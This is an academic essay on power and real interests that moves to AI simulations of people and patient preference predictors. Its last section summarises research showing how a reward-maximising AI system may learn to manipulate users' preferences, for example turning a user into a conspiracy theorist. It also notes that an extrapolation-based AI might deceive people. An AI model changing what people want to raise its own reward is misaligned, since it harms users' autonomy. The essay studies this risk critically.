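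Strictly speaking, the Singur survey is evidence about what people notice or say, not about what they want. Martha Nussbaum described two women whose cases come closer to being evidence about wants. One had a violent, alcoholic husband who wasted the family's money, but she had no sense that he was wronging her. The other did heavy labour at a brick kiln that never promoted women or let them learn the skills it taught to men, and she thought this natural and normal.

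### Goods that count whether or not people want them

Nussbaum can say that this woman is treated badly at the kiln without asking whether she minds. Nussbaum starts from a list of *capabilities*, the things people must be able to do and be to live a fully human life. The list includes living to a normal age, having good health, being safe from assault, using one's mind, and having some control over one's surroundings. Lukes's welfare interests of 2005 partly overlap with it.

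A capability is a real opportunity, which people are free not to take. In Sen's usual example, a person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but the fasting person could have eaten. Similarly, if the owners let the brick-kiln worker train for a skilled job, she would have the capability she now lacks, even if she decided to go on carrying bricks. This makes the standard less paternalistic than it sounds. It is also fairly easy to apply, since an observer can find out whether the kiln trains women without guessing what she would choose.

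Gilabert offers a more general theory. He defines a person's interests as whatever contributes to their well-being, either directly, like friendship, or as a means, like free time to see friends. He defends an *objectivist* view of well-being, on which some things are good for people even if they do not want them. One of his arguments is about how we change our minds. Someone who discovers in middle age that she loves company usually thinks that she had been missing something good for years, even though she hadn't wanted it.

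This is a good argument against the view that people's present wants determine what is good for them. It is weaker against Railton and Sobel, who can say that friendship was good for her all along because she would have wanted it if she had known what it was like.

To decide which goods belong on the list, Gilabert borrows a test from the philosopher Brad Hooker. We imagine two lives that are as similar as possible, except that one contains more of a candidate good, such as knowledge. If the life with more knowledge is better for the person living it, and no other good explains the difference, knowledge belongs on the list.

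*Perfectionists* try to give a deeper explanation of why these goods belong together. They say that people do well by developing and using their capacities. In the traditional version, these are the capacities that make us human. But some human beings lack almost any capacity we might name, and some common human capacities, such as the capacity for cruelty, are not worth developing. Gilabert therefore refers to the *valuable* capacities of each person. This avoids the need to define human nature, but someone still has to say which capacities are valuable, which is much the same as defending a list of goods.

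### What alienated work takes from workers

Gilabert applies his theory to *alienated labour*, the term socialists use for work that people do not control and in which they cannot develop or express themselves. He matches its features with the interests they frustrate:

| Workers' interest | How alienated labour frustrates it |
|---|---|
| Self-determination | Bosses dominate the workers, who have no control over production |
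| Personal development | Repetitive tasks leave their talents unused |
| Mutually supportive cooperation | Colleagues, managers and customers treat one another with indifference or hostility |
| Acting on concern for others | People work only to subsist and consume, not to meet anyone else's needs |
| Knowledge of the world around them | They do not understand the process they are part of |
| A positive sense of themselves | They receive little appreciation or recognition |

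He adds a seventh interest, subsistence, which alienated labour usually does serve.

Gilabert thinks that ideology often works by appealing to interests people really have while exaggerating how well present arrangements serve them. Suppose a steelworker in Gary is content with his job and says that it feeds his family, that nobody forced him to take it, and that he is proud of pulling his weight. Gilabert would not dispute any of this. But a job the worker may refuse serves his interest in self-determination better than slavery would, and less well than a job in which he also has a say.

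The critic therefore claims that another way of organising work would serve the steelworker's interests better, and that such a change is feasible. Gilabert suggests firms that workers manage democratically, a basic income that would let people turn down bad jobs, and health care that does not depend on having a job. He hypothesises that people would be less alienated under these conditions.

This is a much better criticism than calling the steelworker a dupe, because it accepts most of what he says. It is also harder to establish. If a worker-managed mill paid lower wages, he would gain self-determination but lose income, and the list provides no way to weigh a vote on the shift rota against lost pay.

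### Disagreement over the list

Sen has declined to endorse one fixed list of capabilities, partly because he thinks people should decide what matters through public discussion. Anyone who proposes a list has to defend it to people who would have written a different one.

Hooker's test may not settle such disagreements, because people judge the two imaginary lives by the values they already hold. Gilabert, for example, thinks that the ideal of proving one's worth by beating others is an ideological story, and that competitive triumph is only an apparent interest. But if two runners' lives differ only in that one wins more races, many people would say that the winner's life is better for her. Not everybody can win, which is a good reason not to build a society around winning, but this doesn't show that winning is no good to the winner. Gilabert could say that she really benefits from achievement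 or recognition, though a keen runner might disagree.

Gilabert deals with disagreement through *reflective equilibrium*, in which we compare general principles with our judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seem less secure until they fit together. The judgements may themselves be products of ideology, so Gilabert says we should treat none of them as fixed and should include people whose experiences of class, gender and race differ. The final test, he says, is the reflective assent of everyone affected. This is close to the choice under relative autonomy that Lukes proposed in 1974, but for Gilabert people's agreement justifies a claim about their interests without making it true.

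Some proposed basic goods are much more controversial than others. Hardly anyone denies that it is good to be healthy and not to be beaten, and a critic of the smoke in Gary needs to assume nothing more. The interest in developing one's talents at work is easier to dispute, because someone might prefer a dull job that leaves evenings free for a choir. Gilabert doubts that most people could find enough fulfilment outside work. He may be right, but that probably depends on how long the working week is.

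A critic can avoid most of this controversy by keeping the list short, but a short list helps little in the cases radical theorists care about most. A Victorian wife with a kind husband and a good doctor was healthy, safe and well fed, but she lacked control over her own life, and she might have denied that such control was good for a woman.

### Misreading people with few options

The philosopher Serene Khader also judges adaptive preferences by whether they fit with a person's well-being, which she conceives in a way that leaves room for different cultures' ideas of a good life. She warns that outsiders easily misread the choices of deprived people. She prefers her approach to defining an adaptive preference as a failure of autonomy, as some theorists do. She thinks their definition encourages others to discount what deprived people say about their own lives, since there seems little point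 in consulting someone who cannot think for herself.

A woman in a village may always eat last and least for several reasons. She may think she deserves less than her husband, as an aid worker might conclude. But the family may depend on wages he earns by heavy labour, a quarrel about rice may hurt her more than the extra rice would help, or eating last may have a religious meaning for her. If she is avoiding a quarrel, a wage of her own would help her much more than a talk about self-respect. Some women in South Asia secretly sell crops and hide rice, which suggests they know their share is unfair.

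Theorists disagree similarly about women who accept abuse. As *Adaptive Preferences* explains, some hold that these women are irrational or lack autonomy, while others think that accepting abuse can be a sound response to the available alternatives. Nussbaum's example of the woman with the violent husband does not fit the second view well, because someone making the best of a bad situation would normally know that it is bad. However, she might know this and not tell an interviewer.

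Khader's warning is compatible with having a list of basic goods. The woman who eats last is underfed whatever her reasons, and it is reasonable to say that this is bad for her. But we can't infer from this that anyone has shaped her wants. To find that out, we have to look at how she came to have them.

### Intruding on how people form their interests

David West wanted a theory of power to concentrate on how people's wants are formed. He complained that Lukes, despite his libertarian intentions, still left the social critic in the best position to say what an oppressed group's interests were. West called the activities in which people form and discover their interests "formative practices", and he defined power as an unwanted intrusion on them.

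Suppose steelworkers in Gary meet every Friday in a church hall to talk about the mill. If US Steel persuades the pastor to lock the hall, or sends informers so that nobody dares to speak, West can object without taking a position on the mill's smoke, because the company has interfered with the workers' attempt to find out what they want, whatever they would have decided.

West thought that a theory should examine practices people actually engage in, rather than an idealised discussion like the one Habermas imagined. He also thought these practices involve the whole person and not only the intellect. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu developed a similar idea in great detail. He argued that upbringing trains people's bodies as well as their opinions. Girls and boys learn different ways of walking, sitting, talking and looking, and these habits make the social order seem natural to them.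 Bourdieu called such dispositions *habitus* and thought they were very hard to change by argument.

Lukes asks whether Bourdieu's talk of society "inscribing" itself in bodies is more than a suggestive metaphor. He also doubts that the habits are as fixed as Bourdieu thought, since decades of feminism have probably changed how young women use their bodies in sport, for example. But even if Bourdieu exaggerated, he described a difficulty for West. The informers in the church hall intrude on a practice the workers already had, but when a mother teaches her daughter to sit quietly and lower her eyes, her teaching is one of the girl's formative practices rather than an intrusion on them.

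Counting only unwanted influences as power also leaves out the cases where power has succeeded most completely. Steelworkers do not want informers at their meetings, but a woman who has learned to value obedience may be grateful to the people who taught her. An observer could include her case by also counting influences that people *ought* not to want, but the observer would then be correcting people's wants again, which West had hoped to avoid.

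### Would the belief survive?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a test for influences that people have not noticed. Suppose a disadvantaged group thinks its position is just, and thinks so only because the people who benefit have taught it to. Williams asked whether the group's members would give up this belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. He also proposed a "critical theory principle", under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count in its favour if the power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance.

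Rossi (2025), in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, gives the example of a patriarchal society where people believe that "father knows best" because their fathers told them so. A daughter who realises this may well begin to doubt that her father was a reliable source for that belief.

Most of what we learn passes Williams's test, as it should. A man who learned his multiplication tables from a teacher who caned him can check them, and will go on believing them. The test is less reliable when people can't check what they were taught. A daughter brought up to obey her father may also have grown up thinking that fathers are the right people to teach obedience, so discovering that he taught her to obey him will not trouble her. Other people give up beliefs too readily. A teenager who finds out that his school wanted to control him may decide that it also lied about the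 dangers of smoking.

Williams cared about hidden influence in particular because he thought disadvantaged people have an interest in the most basic kind of freedom, which is not being in someone else's power, and especially not in "the unrecognised power of another" (Sleat 2025, *Against Realist Ideology Critique*). So although his test examines how people come by their beliefs, his case for using it appeals to a good he thought they had an interest in, much as Gilabert appeals to self-determination.

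### Radical realism

Rossi and several colleagues want to do without even this assumption. They point out that moral ideals have a political history too, and that an ideal such as freedom may have spread because it suited powerful people. Their approach, *radical realism*, relies on standards for knowledge instead of moral standards. They compare the powerful to people who judge their own case, and who are likely to get it wrong even if they are perfectly sincere. Rossi and the political theorist Uğur Aytac developed the argument in roughly these steps:

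1. A dominant group has an interest in beliefs that justify its position.
2. People tend to reason towards political conclusions that suit them or their group, which psychologists call *politically motivated reasoning*.
3. The group's beliefs about its own position are therefore likely to be biased.
4. Its power helps it to spread these beliefs and to protect them from critics who might have corrected them.
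5. People in that society are therefore not justified in relying on these beliefs.

Rossi and Carlo Argenton applied this kind of argument to the common belief in a right to private property. They used historical anthropology to argue that states and their elites produced the belief, and concluded that nobody should use it to argue about whether a state is legitimate. Aytac and Rossi also discussed Turkey, where President Erdoğan's speeches portray protesters as unruly women and youngsters who do not know their place.

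Rossi intends such arguments to help people judge more reliably by removing some beliefs that they have no good reason to trust. He does not claim that the arguments tell people what to do, or even whether a government is legitimate all things considered. He thinks that people should check whether power has distorted their moral commitments before they rely on them, but he does not want to exclude morality from politics.

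He has recently proposed that researchers can also use the method to learn who has power in a society, by tracing a widespread belief to its source. A belief that no present-day group promotes may be left over from an earlier social order, whereas a belief that landlords or employers actively keep alive is evidence that they can change how others see the world. This is useful to a theorist of power because it does not depend on knowing anybody's interests, and it works even if the belief does nothing to keep the landlords in place. But like Benton's definition of power, it leaves open whether anyone is worse off.

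### Sleat's objections

One of several objections from Matt Sleat, a political theorist who is also a realist but sees no need to avoid morality, is that having an interest in a conclusion doesn't automatically make someone's reasoning biased. The interest gives us grounds for suspicion, but the belief may still be well supported. For example, dentists earn money from people who believe they should have regular check-ups, but that gives people little reason to stop going.

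Sleat adds that this suspicion would apply to every hierarchy, since any belief that justifies a hierarchy suits the people at the top of it. Rossi seems willing to accept this, because he says his approach yields a general case against social hierarchies. That is consistent, but it does little to help someone decide whether the chain of command in a fire brigade is as suspect as a landlord's authority over his tenants. Radical realists could do better by putting more weight on whether critics can be heard. If firefighters can question their officers after each fire without losing their jobs, their belief in the chain of command has survived some criticism, whereas a tenant who would lose his home for questioning his landlord has had no chance to test his belief in the landlord's authority.

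It may also be hard to say which group is dominant. Sleat notes that in current politics white men and their critics sometimes accuse each other of oppression. Rossi would presumably try to answer this with historical and social research. He accepts that such research is never entirely free of moral and political values, but thinks power is less likely to distort standards of knowledge than moral standards.

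Sleat's most ambitious argument is that motivated reasoning makes sense only as an explanation of false beliefs. We say a father is deceiving himself about his son's drug use when the evidence shows that the son is taking drugs. On this view, radical realists have to show that an elite's beliefs are false, not just convenient. That is difficult for moral beliefs, because philosophers disagree about what a moral error is.

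Sleat's objection seems to go too far. If a tobacco company studies its own cigarettes and hides the data, we should ignore its results even if we have no idea what an honest study would find. Rossi relies on a similar view, *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is warranted only if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. But the objection does identify a limit. We can't learn whether an elite's rule is unjust just by rejecting what it says in its own favour, as we can't learn whether the company's cigarettes are dangerous just by ignoring its study.

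### From beliefs to wants

Reliabilism is harder to apply to wants than to beliefs. A reliable way of forming beliefs usually produces true ones. The equivalent for wants would presumably be a process that usually leads people to want what is good for them, but we could not recognise such a process without some idea of what is good for them.

The soft-drinks company in the earlier example used gifts to teach schoolchildren to dislike water. If we judge wants by how they are formed, this one is suspect, because the company profits from it and the children never heard the other side. But suppose a health ministry uses the same methods, including free bottles and catchy songs, to teach children at another school to love water. The ministry also gets what it wants, and its pupils don't hear the other side either. To explain why the company's campaign was so much worse, we have to appeal to the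 harm that soft drinks do to the children's teeth.

Rejecting a want also does not establish what the person wants instead. If we discount the Gary resident's indifference to smoke because US Steel encouraged it, we have not shown that he wants clean air. A critic who says that clean air is good for him anyway is relying on a list of goods.

A list of goods alone cannot show domination, though. Sugar is just as bad for a child who got his sweet tooth from his grandmother, but that does not make her an oppressor. Finding out how B came to want something can help to show that A affected B, while a list of goods can help to show that the effect was against B's interests, and Lukes's 1974 definition of power requires both.

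The Victorian wife who values obedience is still a difficult case even when a critic uses both standards. Mill could tell her who had taught her to obey, what they gained by it, and how few people had been free to tell her otherwise. That would give her a reason to reconsider. But to tell her that obedience was bad for her, he would also have to argue that it is good for a person to run her own life, and she might hear that argument and still reject it.

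## When AI predicts what people would want

Mill could put his case to a wife who valued obedience, but he could not find out what she would have said if nobody had taught her to obey. Lukes's 1974 test and Railton's informed adviser both depend on what people would choose under conditions that do not hold. Until recently, an observer could only guess at such choices. AI systems can now predict, with some success, how particular people will answer questions they have not yet been asked. If these systems could also predict what those people would choose with more knowledge or more freedom, they might supply the counterfactual that a radical theory of power needs.

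### How to simulate a person

Researchers usually simulate someone by giving a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, a long record of what that person has said. They then tell the model to answer a new multiple-choice question as the person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, starting with their life story. Participants also filled in surveys, took a personality test and played games for real money, and two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

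The repeat shows how consistent people are, and we can hardly expect a model to predict a woman's answers better than she can reproduce them herself. In the original version of the study, the simulations matched participants' survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own. A revised version from November 2026 uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares several methods on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

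| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation now scores about 92 per cent when measured against people's own consistency. Guessing the most common answer for everybody would score 75 per cent on the same measure. The simulation therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency, which is a more informative figure than the 92 per cent.

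The model finds the answer in the transcript for about one question in ten. For another four in ten, it can reason from what the person said in the interview. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the rest, the model presumably relies on what it has learned about people in general.

The interviews and surveys did not help predict how people played the games, in which players decided how much money to share or entrust to a stranger. Guessing that everyone would make the average move worked at least as well as any of these simulations. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to simulate a steelworker without his fear of losing his job, because removing that fear changes what is at stake for him.

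Another way to build a simulation is to train a model on other people's past choices. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a model trained on ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Researchers have also used long questionnaires to build "digital twins", which are models of particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7 per cent on Twin-2K-500, one such questionnaire dataset with more than 500 answers from each person. That is about 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency.

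In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The researchers scored each twin by how close its answers were to its human's. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answered 6 when its human answered 5 would get 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, while models that had only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746 and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were slightly better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between twin and human was only 0.20, which means the twins' answers accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

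Newer work answers part of this criticism. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the most detailed simulations agreed with the person they simulated 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts had agreed more with the generic simulation than with the person. Progress has been uneven. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), selecting the relevant parts of each person's answers raised a small model's accuracy on Twin-2K-500 only from about 0.57 to 0.62. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which predicted personality from people's writing, found that models with a low average error often predicted scores close to those of people in general.

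If nearly everyone in Gary, Indiana, puts up with US Steel's smoke, a model that predicts the same of each resident will usually be right. That holds whether residents like the town as it is or US Steel has taught them to expect nothing better. A theorist of power should care which is true, even if a market researcher may not.

### Patients who cannot answer

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. An AI predictor can help only with the counterfactual question.

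According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), even close relatives are rarely right more than 68 per cent of the time about what a patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the usual alternative to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who proposed in 2014 to survey large numbers of people about the treatments they would want and then predict a patient's wishes from facts such as age, education and religion. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first such predictor to use machine learning. It used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time and did better than the participants' partners.

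Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would follow what similar people want and ignore the patient's own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaires.

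Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that this personalised predictor faces a dilemma. If the patient once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family can read the message themselves and see when she wrote it and whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model relies on what people in general want, but still sounds like her. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds the patient's own statements and shows them word for word.

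The search tool is a good idea, but the dilemma leaves out inference. A woman who has described nursing her father through a stroke may have revealed a lot about her wishes without stating them, and a model might make the inference, as it did with the student who had no supervisor. But neither tool would show what someone would want if power had not shaped their wants. If the contented resident of Gary had left thirty years of letters, a search would only find more evidence of that contentment.

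Nobody can check the prediction with the patient it concerns. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept this and point out that relatives' guesses can't be checked either. They suggest testing predictors on healthy people, who can say what they would want in imaginary cases. This is a fair way to compare a model with a relative, as long as both are trying to predict what the patient would actually choose.

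But Earp and colleagues do not want to predict that choice in every case. In reply to their critic Schwan, they say the predictor should aim for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose something else. For example, if a morbid fear of needles had always stopped her from accepting a drip, doctors should not withhold one while she is unconscious.

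Most families would probably agree. But a test on healthy volunteers can show only whether the model correctly predicts that such a woman would refuse the needle. It cannot show what she would choose without the fear, because she has never been without it. The designers also have to decide which fears to remove. The Christian refuses treatment because she fears damnation. If they leave that fear in, the model will predict that she refuses, but if they attribute it to her church and remove it, the model may predict that she consents. The model's accuracy on other questions would not help them decide whether to remove it.

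### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal to give a machine much more intelligent than people, and proposed that it act on predictions of this sort for all of humanity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's volition is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The machine would look for wishes on which these improved versions of us strongly agree.

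Yudkowsky saw that such predictions get worse the further they go. He used *distance* for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to their present self, *spread* for how unpredictable it is, and *muddle* for how much it contradicts itself. The diamond case involves a very short distance. A wish that Fred would accept only after years of education is further off, and one he would find incomprehensible is further still. At long distances, Yudkowsky would be much readier to let our future selves warn us against something than tell us to do it. If the prediction became too chaotic, the machine should stop rather than guess.

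Yudkowsky set stricter limits for people than for machines, which he thought required different precautions. He wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's decision. But people would build the machine and choose how it extrapolates, so their fondness for interfering would still matter.

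He partly conceded this. The programmers have to supply a starting definition of volition, and as he put it, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He hoped the machine would then replace their definition with one humanity would prefer. But the machine would use the programmers' definition to find out what humanity would prefer, and he accepted that different starting points might lead to different results.

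One possible safeguard was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. Yudkowsky doubted whether the past should have a veto over the future, since an American of 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. That is a good reason not to treat the judge's horror as proof of a mistake. Yet if nobody alive today may reject the result, every objection can be put down to the objector's ignorance, just as Polsby's analyst can dismiss anyone who disagrees.

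Other critics doubt that extrapolation would uncover anything definite. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. The hunter-gatherer might come to love the puzzle if he learned enough, but it is hard to believe that he had always wanted to solve it. People also disagree about what makes someone wiser. For example, one teacher would send a student to a logic course, while another would send the same student to church.

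*Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should aim at, objects that the proposal is "volitional all the way down". If our improved selves approved of some kindly deception, the machine would deceive us. *Position* would instead require honesty, accuracy and respect for rules regardless of anyone's extrapolated wishes, because almost every goal depends on them. This would protect people from deception, one familiar way of shaping their wants. But *Position* chooses this restriction and has to defend it by argument, as Gilabert defends his list of goods.

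### Choices that nobody has made

Suppose two models correctly predict everything the contented resident of Gary says and does, including that he will call the air fine, stay away from meetings about smoke and vote for the mayor whom the company likes. In the taste model, this behavior comes from a settled preference, while in the habit model it comes from a habit that would fade within a year if US Steel stopped dominating the town. Both models predict correctly on every test anyone can run while the company still dominates Gary, but by Lukes's test they imply different real interests for the resident. Better scores on the same kind of question would not show which model to believe, because settling that would take data on choices made under conditions that do not exist.

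Models can do well under present conditions and badly when the conditions change. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used records from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters read balanced briefings and discussed policy. Afterwards, the voters' hostility to the opposing party had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab gave the briefings to simulated voters with the same demographic profiles, using five language models. With GPT-5.1, hostility rose by 0.50 points. It fell with three other models, but by five to seven times as much as among the real voters, and it hardly changed with the fifth.

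GPT-5.1 had produced plausible opinions before the briefing, so testing only those opinions would have missed the failure. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, its simulated voters became 0.75 points less hostile. That does not look like people thinking through what they have read.

The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage. The real voters also talked to one another, although adding simulated discussion gave similar results. The simulations had only 13 facts about each voter, and all five models are older than the best ones of late 2026. A newer model with a two-hour interview for each person might well pass, but the test would still be about reading briefings at an organised event, which real people have done. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) likewise distinguishes between a simulation's match with a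 population's opinions and its ability to change its views through discussion as people do.

Someone also has to tell the model what the better conditions are. A doctor might instruct it to answer as the resident would if he knew what smoke does to lungs and had nothing to fear from the company. An engineer at US Steel might add that the resident also understands what smoke controls would do to wages. If the two instructions produce different answers, the difference comes from the doctor and the engineer, although both answers appear in the resident's voice. In Benton's terms this is still other-ascription, though a figure such as "83 per cent likely to want clean air" makes it look like a measurement.

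The problem gets worse if officials act on the prediction. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) uses "pre-emptive power" to mean the ability to act on forecasts before visible decisions take place. If a mayor skips a vote because a model has already predicted the result, residents lose the chance to show that the model was wrong.

### What natural experiments and later review can add

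Researchers can sometimes test a prediction when conditions change. Before a company town's only employer closes, or a village holds its first secret ballot, they could interview the residents, record what a model predicts each of them will want two years later, and then go back and ask. In Gary, such a test could have distinguished the taste model from the habit model. The test would provide much better evidence than a high score on present opinions, because the researchers could not adjust the prediction afterwards.

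A model that passed many such tests would deserve some trust in its predictions about the next company town. But it would still have learned from changes that brought their own influences, as the French Revolution did. People who leave a dominated group also tend to differ from those who stay, so their later choices are a doubtful guide to what the others would want. And nobody has yet lived in some of the conditions radical theorists care about most. If there has never been a society without any trace of the idea that wives should obey, no model can learn from women who grew up in one.

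*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses opinion shifts in real deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people. These polls provide data on people who have more information and time to talk than usual. But using their results as a standard assumes that deliberating this way is a better way to form an opinion than, say, asking an elder, and the data cannot show that.

The person could also review the prediction later. A patient who recovers can say whether the doctors chose correctly, but Earp and colleagues point out that her answer may differ from the one she would have given before her illness, since serious illness can change what people care about. Patients who die because doctors followed a mistaken prediction cannot complain about it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life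 care in ways that are hard to foresee, so some would disagree with an earlier prediction even if it was correct at the time.

Reviewing a prediction works better before anyone acts on it. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that the predictor could draft a patient's written instructions while she is well, so that she can correct and sign them. The prediction is then a proposal, and her own statement is what finally counts. Someone could likewise use a model to tell the resident of Gary that people like him usually come to prefer clean air within a year of moving away, and invite him to spend a summer elsewhere to see whether he does too.

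A person shown an AI's forecast of what he would want could reject it, which Benton thought the observer's method never really allowed. He would still be open to influence, since reading a confident forecast of his own opinion may be part of why he comes to hold it. The model's owner could also choose which forecast to show him.

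## When AI changes what people would want

A forecaster who can change people's minds can make a forecast come true. Suppose Martin spends his evenings gardening or seeing friends, and an app predicts that he would come to prefer its feed of short videos. The app then shows him videos until he does. If his eventual choice determines his real interests, the app has served them. By the same standard, if it had got him hooked on online poker instead, poker would have been in his real interests. This standard is circular, because the app's success in changing Martin counts as proof that the change was good for him.

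In principle, Lukes's 1974 test avoids this by asking what B would choose independently of A's power. Without the app, Martin would choose the garden. But once the app has changed him, his own account is poor evidence of what he would choose without it. He will remember preferring the garden, but will probably say he didn't know what he was missing.

Parents and churches have always raised people who later approve of their upbringing, so the problem is not new. But an AI system can do something like trying thousands of approaches on thousands of people and keeping whichever works best, which no parent can do. It may learn to change what people want even if nobody told it to.

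### A model of changeable preferences

Engineers often train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on a *reward function*, a rule for scoring results. If the system exists to help someone, the scores should represent what that person wants. Engineers usually assume those wants stay the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens without that assumption.

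In their model, a person can be in any of several "cognitive states", which include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each state, written θ, has its own scores:

*R_θ(s, a, s′) = the score that a person in state θ gives to action a when it changes the situation from s to s′*

The system's actions affect the person as well as her situation. She might therefore score the same action differently before and after it changes her, and the designer has to decide which score to use.

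One of their examples is Bob, who wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories. He scores each step 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy content. But the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it 100. Suppose the designer adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and converting him earns 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he would have hated the idea beforehand.

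Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where a person who moves from the first to the second cannot change back. If the changed person can give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system that maximizes the total score and plans far enough ahead will change the person, even if nobody intends it to. The smaller the advantage, the further ahead the system has to plan.

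They think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this, since people click on what they want at that moment. Making a system plan less far ahead would prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others. For example, a system that is trained only to get the next click will favour clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn that clickbait eventually puts people off.

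### The feed and the guitar

Suppose Martin values an evening offline at 10 and an evening on the feed at 4. The app could change him so that he values an evening on the feed at 12 and still values an evening offline at 10. Today he would reject that change, because it would replace evenings worth 10 to him with evenings worth 4, but afterward he would approve of it, because his evenings on the feed would be worth 12 to him and evenings offline only 10.

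Requiring both today's Martin and the later Martin to approve a change would block the feed, but it would also block many things that people learn to love slowly. Suppose the system could teach Martin the guitar instead. He values an evening of guitar at 2 now and would value it at 20 once he could play. Today's Martin would still rather be in the garden, so he wouldn't approve the lessons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. Here is what each rule implies for a month of Martin's evenings, assuming that he would not have changed by himself and (generously to the guitar teacher) that one evening is enough to change him:

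| Rule | Feed | Guitar |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the scores Martin gives at the time | Change him | Change him |
| Use the scores of the Martin who exists at the end | Change him | Change him |
| Use the scores of today's Martin | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Use the scores of the Martin who would have existed without the system | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Add up the scores he gives at the time, but forbid any influence on them | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
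| Consider only the next evening | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Use the scores of whichever Martin the designer trusts most | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| Require every possible Martin to prefer the result to inaction, or at least not mind | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under the first rule, for instance, thirty evenings on the feed total 4 + (29 × 12) = 352, compared with 300 for thirty evenings offline. This comparison also assumes that both Martins score on the same scale. If the app had merely made him easier to please, he might give everything a 12.

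Only the rule that lets the designer pick the judge can separate the feed from the guitar, and the distinction then comes from the designer's choice. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point by comparing Bob with Diana. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but will be glad of it once she feels energetic. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. No rule based only on the scores can match both judgments. A fuller description of the two cases might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that a system could reliably learn everything relevant from people's feedback.

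Letting a person's present self decide everything is not safe either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that follows the scores he gives now will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

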